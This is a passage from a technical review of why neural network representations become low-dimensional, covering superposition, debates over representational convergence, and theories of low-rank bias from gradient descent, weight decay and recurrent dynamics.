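However, linear spread cannot fully determine the dimension estimates. Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian cloud had the same covariances as the real activity, and therefore the same entropy, but a much higher TwoNN estimate. Their 90% counts stayed much the same after training, while the TwoNN estimates changed. This does not directly contradict Schulte and Rügamer's finding, because entropy and the 90% count weight directions differently. Schulte and Rügamer measured only pretrained networks, so repeating their comparison before and after training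 would be a useful test.

The earlier measurements remain useful as descriptions. Models trained separately on different kinds of data show similar profiles, the profiles depend on training, and the last-layer estimate predicted test error in the 14 image networks. But a rise in estimated dimension is no longer evidence that a network has added coordinates, and a fall, which the theorem allows, may only mean that some directions have become weaker. The same caution applies to the intrinsic dimensions that Recanatesi and colleagues reported, but not to Farrell's participation ratios, which measure linear spread directly.

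### More features than dimensions

Even with a correct count of dimensions, researchers would not know how many features a network represents. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a passage is in French, that the network represents as a direction in its hidden space. A network can store more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. If all the directions had to be perpendicular to each other, a layer could hold only as many features as it has units.

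Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. A feature's readout is the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its readout is 1. The other two dot products are −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three readouts are correct.

Errors appear when several features are active together. If two are active at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.5. If all three are active at that strength, their directions cancel and every readout is zero. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

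Wide layers can hold many more directions than narrow ones with little interference between any two. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, so a layer of that width can hold far more than 4,096 such directions.

Suppose the three features in the plane are active one at a time, equally often and at varying strengths. The hidden vectors then lie on three line segments that meet at the origin. Their intrinsic dimension is 1 and their participation ratio is 2, but they represent 3 features. A bias towards few dimensions could therefore lead a network to pack the same features into fewer dimensions rather than represent fewer features.

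### Do different models converge?

If training favours simple representations, different models might end up with similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. "Platonic" refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

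Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by measuring the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Models that could solve more tasks were more alike. They also compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched on average. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with the ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment.

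Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. The first is the contravariance principle, applied to the number of tasks a model has to solve. The second is that larger models can get closer to the best representation. The third is simplicity bias. They suggest that networks prefer simple fits, and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Without this preference, a larger model could arrive at a complicated solution of its own, because it has more ways to fit the same data.

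*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also singles out simplicity bias as the explanation for convergence most relevant to its analysis. But convergence is weak evidence of simplicity bias. If only one representation worked for the tasks, any successful training method would find it, whether or not the method favored simplicity. Simplicity bias also produces convergence only if different models have roughly the same simplest solution. And a "simple fit to the data" is a simple function, which many different representations can compute.

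Huh and colleagues support the simplicity explanation with a diagram and earlier research, including the low-rank work. Their comparisons between models do not measure how simple each representation is. They also acknowledge other influences on convergence, such as researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware.

### Tests of the convergence claim

Gröger and colleagues tested whether the convergence was real by recalculating it for 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the language models' capability, before and after applying their shuffling correction for chance similarity:

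| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares two representations after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The original claim relied mainly on mutual nearest neighbours, so its central result survived, but that result is narrower than a shared geometry. As models became more capable, their representations became more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. For instance, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the reason for this difference between neighbours and overall geometry is still an open question.

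*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialized models were more similar to each other than trained ones. It attributes a substantial part of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture. The comparison does not show how large that part is, because training could have replaced some of the original similarity with new similarity. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

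Critics also disagree about what the similarity means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for more attention to how models use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

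None of these comparisons isolates simplicity bias. To do that, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the bias while keeping the data, architecture and performance the same, then check whether separately trained models became more or less alike. Huang and colleagues came close to this in small recurrent networks by penalizing rank and total absolute weight. Doing this with large models would require several pretraining runs at each penalty strength.

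## Theory of why feedforward representations become low-rank

Theorists have two main explanations for why a feedforward network might use few dimensions. One is that gradient descent starting from small weights learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The other is that a penalty on large weights in effect penalizes every extra dimension. Both explanations are exact for simple linear networks but require further assumptions for nonlinear ones. Several of the results concern a network's weights rather than its hidden activity.

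### Strong patterns first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how gradient descent trains a linear network with one hidden layer, y = W₂W₁x. It uses singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are correlated.

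Let a be the strength of the weights that carry a mode into the hidden layer, and b the strength of the weights that carry it out. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. With time measured in suitable units, gradient descent follows

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each strength grows in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are tiny. If they start equal, the product u = ab follows

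u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is its starting value. At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and then it levels off at s. The time needed to learn a mode is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose one mode has strength 3, another has strength 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.000001. The hidden activity extends a distance proportional to √u along each mode's direction, which gives these effective ranks:

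| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Effective rank of hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.9 |

At time 4 the network has learned the strong mode but barely started on the weak one, so stopping there leaves a representation that is almost rank 1. If training continues, the network learns the weak mode too, and the representation ends up with the two dimensions the task requires.

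Small starting weights also limit the final representation of a wide network to about as many dimensions as the task requires. Gradient descent does not tend to strengthen activity in the readout null space, so activity there that starts small stays small.

### What sequential learning depends on

The exact formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the modes start small, balanced (a = b) and separate from one another. Saxe and colleagues found it also closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. A tanh network trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each followed similar curves, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

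Without small, balanced initial weights, the network can learn the same function with a different representation. The equations keep a² − b² constant during training. Suppose a starts at 10 for both modes and b starts at 0. By the end of training, b is about 0.3 for the strong mode and 0.1 for the weak one, while a is still about 10 for both. In this regime, called lazy learning, the final outputs are the same as before, but the hidden activity has two equally strong directions throughout training. The network also learns both modes at the same rate, so there is no rank-1 stage.

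The modes must also differ in strength. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) points out that if all the modes are equally strong, a linear network learns them together and goes straight from rank 0 to full rank.

Sequential learning also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, makes each weight update about equally large in every direction in which the gradient is not zero. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) showed that with a simplified version of Muon, all modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish first.

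They then trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through a shared 64 × 64 layer. Every pairing of an input kind with an output kind required the same mapping of four items, but the training data included only some of the pairings. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the included pairings perfectly. With gradient descent, the shared layer ended at approximately rank 4, the dimension of the task, and the network also answered correctly for the missing pairings. With simplified Muon, the layer had a much higher effective rank, and the network did poorly on the missing pairings.

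This is good evidence that gradient descent favours low rank, because the same network could fit the same data with a higher-rank solution. But the two networks computed different functions on the missing pairings, so the preference may be for simple functions rather than for low rank itself, as may also be true of Huh and colleagues' linear networks.

### Sequential learning in nonlinear networks

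Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to networks with ReLU units, convolutions or attention. They call a solution simple if the architecture can express it with few units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). In their explanation, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for much of its training.

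Such a network first approaches a solution that a narrow network could reach. This solution is often a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error still falls in some directions. The network stays near it for a while, then leaves by gaining another effective unit and approaches the next saddle point. Linear networks gain rank in this way, ReLU networks gain kinks in their output function, and attention models gain heads.

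The order of learning can come from the initial weights instead of the data. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, it depends on which head starts with the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.04.

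Large random starting weights generally remove these stages, but large low-rank ones do not, so the stages don't strictly require small starting weights. Tanh networks with small starting weights also develop nearly rank-1 weights at first, but they probably don't go on to move from saddle to saddle.

The analysis of these dynamics covers only networks with two layers of weights. For deeper ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how training from very small weights leaves its starting point, which is a saddle. They proved that along the fastest escape route, the weights and hidden activity are close to rank 1 in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the share of the sum of squared singular values that comes from all but the largest is at most proportional to 1/√ℓ. Early layers can have higher rank, as in their example where the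 first weight matrix has rank 2.

Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture that later stages add dimensions one at a time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers the saddle-to-saddle account most applicable to early learning and simple settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the account's connection to how attention heads specialize in transformers is not yet fully established in realistic models.

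### Why weight decay favours low rank

Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In a linear network with two layers of weights, many pairs a and b have the product s. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, the cheapest pair has a = b = √s and costs 2s. With L layers, the cheapest way to produce s is for each layer to contribute a factor of s^(1/L), which costs L s^(2/L) in total. The same reasoning extends to matrices. The smallest sum of squared weights that gives a product with singular values s₁, s₂, … is

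cost = L Σ sᵢ^(2/L).

As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero s and stays at 0 when s is 0. The cost per layer therefore approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. The table compares the cost per layer of two linear maps:

| Layers | One singular value of 3 | Two singular values of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.17 |
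| 100 | 1.02 | 2.02 |

With a single layer, the penalty favours spreading the map over two dimensions. With three or more, it favours concentrating the map in one.

Two layers are enough for weight decay to remove weak modes. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that in a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated, equal-variance inputs, a penalty of strength λ reduces a mode of strength s to s − λ, or to zero if s ≤ λ. With λ = 1.5, modes of strength 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0, so the rank falls from 2 to 1. The same penalty on a single weight matrix would shrink them to 1.2 and 0.4, leaving the rank at 2.

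The network that loses the weak mode computes a different function, with a larger error on the data. But weight decay can also simplify a representation without changing the function. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that weight decay balances the two layers, and that any imbalance shrinks exponentially during training if the weights stay bounded. Hidden activity that does not affect the output requires input weights with no matching output weights, so weight decay removes it, even if it starts large. Small starting weights only prevent such activity from growing.

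### Bottleneck rank

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extended the argument about depth to fully connected networks with ReLU-like units. A nonlinear function has no singular values, so Jacot uses its bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two piecewise linear steps, one that maps the inputs to k numbers and one that maps those numbers to the outputs. For example, the function that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, |x₁ + x₂|) has a bottleneck rank of 1 because x₁ + x₂ determines both outputs, even though the outputs form a V shape that spans two dimensions.

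In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), Jacot approximates the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a function f with L layers as

cost ≈ L R₀(f) + R₁(f).

R₀ is a kind of rank. Jacot proved that it equals the bottleneck rank for a large set of functions and conjectured that the two are always equal. R₁ measures irregularity and is large when the function stretches small differences between inputs into large differences between outputs.

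The second term matters because a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can place the training inputs along a line, then bend the line to pass through all the required outputs. If the outputs fill a plane, the line has to wind back and forth between them, which makes the second term, R₁, large. For data with a true rank of 2, the R₁ of a rank-1 fit grows roughly as log N with the number of examples N, which is about 14 for a million examples. Using rank 1 instead of 2 reduces the first term by the depth L, so if we ignore constants, the rank-1 fit has a smaller total only in networks with more than about 14 layers. Jacot showed that in networks that are too deep, the solution with the smallest total has a rank of about 1, and argued that the range of depths that recover the true rank grows with the number of examples.

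Jacot trained networks of up to about 30 layers on artificial data with a true rank of 2. As depth increased, the rank of the middle weight matrix fell from 3 to 2 and then lower. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. The sum of squared weights followed lines such as 3L + 32 and 2L + 34, where L is the depth, and the slopes match the rank as the theory predicts. Jacot never saw a trained network fit the data with too low a rank, but often saw one fit it with too high a rank.

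If a very deep network with L layers represents a function of rank k, and its sum of squared weights is close to the minimum for that function, then almost every weight matrix has k singular values near 1, and its other singular values are at most proportional to 1/√L. Only a few layers, typically near the input and output, have higher rank.

Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activity. If a layer has a leftover singular value of 0.1 and the incoming activity has size 100 in that direction, the layer still passes on activity of size 10. Jacot gives an example in which the hidden activity of the network with the smallest parameter norm grows without limit as layers are added. To prove that the activity of almost every layer is close to k-dimensional, Jacot also assumes balanced layers and a limit on how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. Training with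 a large learning rate can impose that limit because such training is unstable around more sensitive solutions.

These results require very deep networks and either weight decay or something with a similar effect, such as long training with cross-entropy loss. They also describe solutions whose weights are nearly as small as possible, and gradient descent may not reach such solutions.

### When clustered activity makes the weights low-rank

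Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, in *Neural Rank Collapse* (2024), derive low-rank weights without assuming linear units or great depth. When training with weight decay reaches a stationary point, the pull of the penalty exactly cancels the gradient of the error, so each weight matrix satisfies

λW = −(gradient of the error with respect to W).

W therefore has the same rank as the gradient. Each training example adds a matrix of rank at most 1 to the gradient, because that matrix is the outer product of a vector of incoming activity and a vector of error signals.

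Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and some layer gives all the images of a class the same hidden vector. The layers after it receive only ten distinct inputs, each with one label. These layers' gradients and weight matrices therefore have rank at most 10, even if each layer has 1,000 units.

If the images of a class form a tight cluster instead of a single point, the weights are only approximately low-rank. The argument bounds their distance from the nearest matrix of rank 10 or less by MV/λ, where V is the variance within the clusters and M depends on how sharply the gradient changes inside a cluster. Tighter clusters bring the weights closer to low rank, and so does stronger weight decay if M and V stay the same. The argument requires weight decay, because without it the equation no longer relates the weights to the gradient. It also requires training to be at or near a stationary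 point.

Zangrando and colleagues show that clustered activity leads to low-rank weights, but they assume the clustering, so their theorem cannot explain why a network compresses its representation.

### Local rank late in training

Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) measure compression with the local rank in *Learning to Compress*. For each input, they compute the Jacobian of a layer, which describes how small changes in the input affect the layer's hidden units before the nonlinearity. The local rank is the number of singular values of this Jacobian above a threshold ε, averaged over the data. For example, the representation (x, x²) spans two dimensions, but its local rank is 1 when ε is small because the input x can change in only one direction.

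The experiments used two networks, one with 200 units per hidden layer trained on Gaussian data with 100 inputs and two outputs, and another trained on handwritten digits. In both networks, the local rank of every layer dropped significantly near the end of training. The theory of sequential learning, in which rank rises as the network learns more modes, assumes very small starting weights. A network with ordinary random weights responds to many input directions from the start, so its rank can fall during training without contradicting that theory.

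The result is harder to interpret because the threshold ε is fixed. If every response in a layer became half as strong, some singular values would fall below ε even though their relative sizes had not changed. An effective rank of the same Jacobian would distinguish this shrinkage from a real loss of directions.

Patel and Shwartz Ziv also proved an upper limit on local rank for at least one layer, but not necessarily every layer, of a network with the smallest weights that fit the data. Under suitable assumptions, gradient descent on a classification task can approach a point that meets the basic conditions for such a minimum but isn't the minimum. The proof therefore doesn't explain why local rank fell in every layer.

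### Weight decay in transformers

Attention layers contain products of two weight matrices, so the two-layer argument applies to them. The product of the query and key matrices determines how much each token draws on the others, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what information it receives from them. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products, and that this could harm language models.

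*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank, but at the usual setting of 0.1 the query–key and value–projection products were both still close to the highest rank their shape allows. In a model with 1 billion parameters, raising the setting to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product and barely changed that of the value–projection product. In the Llama-2 models, settings above 1.0 made the value–projection rank collapse, and performance dropped significantly. Weight decay therefore does push towards low rank, but typical settings may be too weak to have much effect.

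The theory for whole networks applies less directly to transformers. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that weight decay makes weight matrices low-rank on average, but its conditions exclude the residual connections, layer normalization and softmax attention that practical transformers use. In its experiments, stronger weight decay also produced lower-rank weights in networks that misclassified many examples, so low rank does not show that a network has learned a good simple solution.

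A low-rank query–key product in attention does not imply that the hidden vectors occupy few dimensions. The product affects only how much information each token takes from the others, and the residual connection carries each token's existing hidden vector past the attention layer. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay generally made it easier for a linear classifier to predict a text's sentiment and topic from the hidden vectors, but this does not show that the vectors occupied fewer dimensions.

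## Theory of why recurrent dynamics become low-dimensional

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every time step, so the effects of a small change to that matrix can build up over a trial. In most theories of how these networks learn, gradient descent from small weights adds only a few new directions to the matrix, though this depends on the starting weights and on what training penalises.

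### Low-rank changes to the weights

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained 256-unit tanh networks on a two-bit flip-flop, a context-dependent decision and delayed discrimination. They split each trained recurrent matrix into its random starting value and the change that training had made:

W = W₀ + ΔW

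They then kept W₀ but replaced ΔW with only its strongest rank-1 components. In networks that started with no recurrent weights, the error fell to about zero with two components for the flip-flop, four for the context-dependent decision and six for delayed discrimination. In networks with random starting weights, two to ten components brought the error below 5% of its initial value. The training procedure did not limit the rank of ΔW, which could have been as high as 256.

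The whole matrix W still has full rank, because W₀ does. The learned change also depends on the particular W₀ the network started with. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ after training, performance dropped sharply unless W₀ was very weak. In a larger network that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, they recovered the trained accuracy by keeping W₀ and ten components of each learned change. When they truncated the whole matrices instead, they needed more than half of the 256 components to come close.

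They explained the low rank with a linear network that receives a constant input through weights m and must bring its output, read out through weights w, to a target value. Only W changes during training. Once the network has settled, its output is y = w · (I − W)⁻¹m, and gradient descent follows

dW/dτ = (target − y) p qᵀ, where p = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹w and q = (I − W)⁻¹m.

The vector q is the settled hidden state, and p measures how strongly perturbing each unit would affect the output. At any moment, the change in W is the outer product of p and q, so it has rank 1. The total change ΔW can have a higher rank only if p or q changes direction as W changes. If W₀ is zero, p and q stay in the plane containing w and m, so ΔW has rank at most 2.

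Random starting weights make more directions available, but training is usually over before they matter. The strongest component of ΔW at first grows in proportion to training time, and the second grows in proportion to the cube of training time. For a target of 0.5 and no starting weights, the approximate formulas give these components sizes of about 0.41 and 0.01 around the time learning should finish. Random starting weights also speed up learning by amplifying the effect of each change. At g = 0.6, the simplest version of the theory predicts that training takes 41% as long as at g = 0.

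This derivation covers one input, one output and a task that specifies only the final resting value. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (Pellegrino, 2023) derived more general bounds on the rank of the weights throughout training, and showed that low rank emerges when the task is low-dimensional. In networks fitted to neural recordings from a motor learning task, the weights stayed within a fixed low-dimensional subspace throughout learning.

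### From an error to a change in hidden activity

A low-rank change to the weights does not by itself determine the dimension of the activity, because the network applies the change again and again. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues follow an error through a single step of gradient descent to the change it causes in the hidden states:

change in hidden states = −P K P*(error)

P, K and P* are linear operators. Each takes a value for every trial, time and hidden unit, and returns another such set of values:

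1. P*, the backward form of the propagator, carries the errors back through time. It gives the effect on the total error of a small push to each hidden unit at each moment.
2. K, the parameter operator, converts these effects into the pushes that one update to the weights can actually produce.
3. P, the propagator, carries those pushes forward, because a change in one hidden state alters the states that follow.

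K is restrictive because all trials and times share the same weights. Let f(t) be the vector of unit activities at moment t, and d(s) the push that would best reduce the error at moment s. Gradient descent adds up the outer products d(s)f(s)ᵀ over all moments to get its update to W. At moment t, the update therefore produces the push

Σ d(s) [f(s) · f(t)], summed over s.

A correction meant for one moment spreads to every other moment in proportion to how similar the activity is at the two moments. The matrix of these similarities, f(s) · f(t), has rank at most the dimension of the activity. Training the input weights adds a second matrix, of similarities between inputs. The rank of K across trials and times is therefore at most the dimension of the activity plus the dimension of the input. If the activity spans three dimensions and the input two, one update can produce at most five linearly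 independent patterns over time and trials, even in a network with 1,000 units.

Hazelden and colleagues measured these ranks in 500 networks trained on MemoryPro, with initialization scales g from 0 to 3. Their "effective rank" is the 95% count, not the entropy-based measure. Before training, the effective rank of K rose with g, but only to about 7 at g = 3. After training, it was in a similar range regardless of g. P had a high rank throughout. In an untrained network with g = 1, the full product P K P* had a low rank, like K. They conclude that K acts as a bottleneck that causes dynamic collapse, the convergence of a recurrent network during training to low-dimensional dynamics such as fixed points.

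Networks that started with larger weights still had higher-dimensional activity after training than those that started with small weights, although training quickly suppressed their chaos. Before training, one network with g = 2.33 needed about 40 principal components to explain 95% of the variance.

The bottleneck therefore explains only part of the collapse. It limits how many new patterns an update can introduce, which helps explain why activity that starts low-dimensional stays low-dimensional. It does not explain why existing dimensions disappear. A low-rank update can remove many dimensions at once if it stabilises a chaotic network, but that depends on the effect of the update as well as its rank.

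The decomposition also helps explain how tasks come to share dynamics. P acts on each trial separately, so an error on one task can affect activity on another only through K. Hazelden and colleagues trained 20 GRU networks to respond towards or away from a direction that either stayed visible or had to be remembered. Partway through training, the networks' activity began to group the tasks by response (towards or away) instead of by whether they required memory. From the start of training, when two tasks had the same response, the changes they caused in each other's activity had tended to point the same way.

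This fits Turner and Barak's view that the path of training leads to reuse, although aligned activity does not necessarily mean shared fixed points. In a separate test, the grouping became less predictable when the initial scale exceeded about 6.

### One eigenvalue leaves the crowd

Theorists can follow the whole course of training for some simple linear networks. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues study a network that receives random noise and must keep a running total in which older inputs count for less. An input from t time units ago should count e^(−r* t) times as much as a current one, where r* is the required forgetting rate. A single hidden direction can keep this total if the recurrent weight matrix W has an eigenvalue of 1 − r* along it, which is 0.8 when r* = 0.2.

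Before training, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g around zero. If g is small, none is near 0.8. As the weights align, W grows along the direction they share, which pulls one eigenvalue out of the disc. From then on, just two numbers describe the training of all N(N + 2) weights: the network's forgetting rate r, which is 1 minus the outlying eigenvalue, and the strength k of the input and readout weights. The error is

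k⁴/(2r) − 2k²/(r + r*) + 1/(2r*).

It reaches zero at k = 1 and r = r*. The network then holds its memory in an approximate line attractor, and its activity is roughly one-dimensional.

If g is greater than 0.8, the disc already contains the required eigenvalue. A very wide network can then learn lazily, and its final dynamics keep the many dimensions of the random starting network, even though the task is the same.

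A damped oscillation with forgetting rate r* and frequency ω requires a pair of eigenvalues, 1 − r* ± iω. For r* = 0.1 and ω = 1, these lie 1.35 from zero. A stable random linear network has g below 1, so its eigenvalues start in a disc of radius less than 1, and training has to move two of them out of the disc whatever the initial scale.

Bordelon and colleagues also show that the running-total task does not require low-dimensional dynamics. They construct chains in which each unit drives only the next, and the error shrinks exponentially with chain length. The one-dimensional solution therefore reflects a bias of gradient descent from small random weights. Their theory is harder to extend to richer tasks. When a task requires three timescales, the outlying eigenvalues collide and separate several times during training, which the researchers can simulate but not yet predict.

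### From chaos to order

Linear networks cannot be chaotic, so they cannot show how training suppresses chaos. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, developed a theory for large tanh networks. They use the same factor γ as Huang and colleagues, where larger values give more feature learning. They train the networks with noisy gradient descent and a penalty on squared weights until the distribution of weights stops changing. The theory describes this final distribution but not how the weights change during training to reach it.

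Let C(t, t′) be the average product of a unit's activities at times t and t′, and C_y the corresponding table for the target output. In the limit of low training noise, the trained network's C minimises

S_random(C) + (γ²/2) tr(C⁻¹C_y).

The first term alone gives the activity of a random network. The second is large when a temporal pattern in the target is weak in the activity. If a pattern has strength 1 in the target and 0.01 in the activity, it adds 50γ² to the total, compared with 0.5γ² if it also has strength 1 in the activity. When γ is small, the readout can amplify a weak pattern without adding much to the total, but when γ is large, the network has to strengthen the pattern in its activity.

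Clark and colleagues trained networks with g > 1 to produce one period of a two-dimensional sine wave without any input, then let them keep running. Every network fitted the training period. Networks with small γ were chaotic and did not keep repeating the wave, while those with γ above a critical value settled into a limit cycle. The critical value rose with g, because stronger random weights produce stronger chaos.

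As γ increased, the participation ratio of the activity first rose and then fell towards 2, the value for a pure oscillation. It rose at first because the learned oscillation added to the chaos before replacing it. A moderate amount of feature learning can therefore increase the dimension of a network's activity.

The theory does not isolate the bias of gradient descent, because the weight penalty and the noise also help to determine the final weights.

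Clark and colleagues also trained 1,024-unit networks to reproduce the activity of eight muscles recorded while a monkey made 27 kinds of reach. Removing the outlying eigenvalues from the trained weights substantially increased the error, while removing those in the disc made almost no difference. The networks reproduced the muscle activity fairly accurately at all values of γ. But for most networks with g > 1, similarity to the monkey's motor cortex, as measured by CKA, peaked at a γ of about 0.1 and fell at larger values. The drop was weaker with some other measures.

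### Remembering one number

In their 2026 work on efficiency and robustness, Qian and Pehlevan compare the solutions that minimise different costs. Their network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay T. The output at all other times is unconstrained. After the pulse, the hidden state of the linear network follows

dh/dt = −h + Wh, starting from h(0) = zb,

where b contains the input weights. The output is c · h, with the readout vector c fixed at length 1.

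The simplest solution is W = a c cᵀ, which has one nonzero eigenvalue, a, along the readout direction. Activity in that direction decays at the rate 1 − a. To leave the right amount after the delay, b must have length e^((1−a)T). The sum of the squared recurrent and input weights is therefore

weight cost = a² + e^(2(1−a)T).

The activity cost is the squared length of h added up over all time, including after the output. For T = 2 and a pulse of size 1, the costs are:

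| a | Weight cost | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.02 | 52 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit |

When recurrence is weak, most of the signal fades, so the input weights have to be very large. As the recurrence strength *a* approaches 1, the signal barely fades and the weight penalty approaches 2.

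Using more directions makes the weights less efficient. A single eigenvalue of 0.71 and two eigenvalues of 0.5 both give a total squared recurrent weight of 0.5. If the readout lies along one of the modes, the total weight penalty is 3.7 with one eigenvalue and 7.9 with two. Qian and Pehlevan proved that for delays longer than 1, no stable network of any rank has a weight penalty below 2. A single persistent mode is therefore the minimum-norm solution.

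Gradient descent from small weights also finds a rank-1 solution, but not always a stable one. As in Bordelon and colleagues' network, the input, recurrent and readout weights align. Qian and Pehlevan showed that the weights then grow along a path on which a equals T/2 times the squared length of b. For T = 2, this path ends at a = 1, the edge of stability. For T = 3, it ends at about 1.10, so the activity keeps growing after the output. For delays longer than 2, Qian and Pehlevan had to cap a at 1 during training to reach the minimum-norm solution.

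### When activity is costly

A single mode is a poor solution if the aim is to minimise activity instead of squared weights. For T = 2, its activity penalty cannot fall below about 5.4, because activity that persists until the output also persists afterwards. Qian and Pehlevan proved that the activity penalty for N units is at least T/N, and that a chain of units can come within a factor of about π of this limit. With 100 units and T = 2, the limit is 0.02, and a chain can reach about 0.06.

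In such a chain, the pulse starts as weak activity far from the readout. Each unit passes an amplified signal to the next, and the signal reaches the readout at time T as a brief burst. Longer chains produce shorter bursts but need many strong connections. For a chain of N units, the penalty on squared weights grows roughly as N³/T². If λ is the strength of this penalty relative to the penalty on activity, the best chain length is proportional to λ^(−1/4)T^(3/4), so reducing λ by a factor of 16 doubles the length.

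The exact powers apply only to chains, but other networks can benefit from many dimensions too. Qian and Pehlevan built one from oscillations at many frequencies, which reinforce one another at time T and largely cancel before then. Its activity penalty also falls in proportion to 1/N.

They found the same tendency in tanh networks trained to remember whether a pulse was +1 or −1. When weights were heavily penalised, training produced low-rank weights and stored the two values as stable fixed points. Below a critical value of λ, these fixed points disappeared, and the networks used high-rank weights to produce a burst of activity when the output was due. Gradient descent can therefore reach high-rank solutions if the penalty favours them, much as the 2025 similarity penalty led to alternative solutions.

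### The price of quiet memories

Networks with little activity during the delay are sensitive to noise. At each moment, let s(t) measure how much a small push to each hidden unit would change the final output. For a pulse of size 1, the linear network must satisfy

s(t) · h(t) = 1

throughout the delay, because the hidden state has to carry the whole signal. If h is small, s must be large, and a large s amplifies random fluctuations as well as the signal. Qian and Pehlevan derived that the activity cost multiplied by the total squared sensitivity is at least T².

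Suppose T = 2 and each unit receives independent noise of variance σ² per unit of time. In a network with a single mode near a = 1, the output noise variance is about 2σ². In the 100-unit chain with an activity cost of 0.06, the variance must be at least about 64σ². The chain is actually much more sensitive to noise than this lower bound suggests, because its sensitivity grows exponentially with length when each step amplifies the signal.

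When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty on this sensitivity, the most efficient networks kept a roughly constant level of activity throughout the delay. The penalty limits how far a network can reduce its activity, but it does not restore the rank-1 solution if the penalty on weights is small.

In linear feedforward networks, by contrast, small weights, low activity and robustness to noise tend to go together.

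### Explained variance and causal influence

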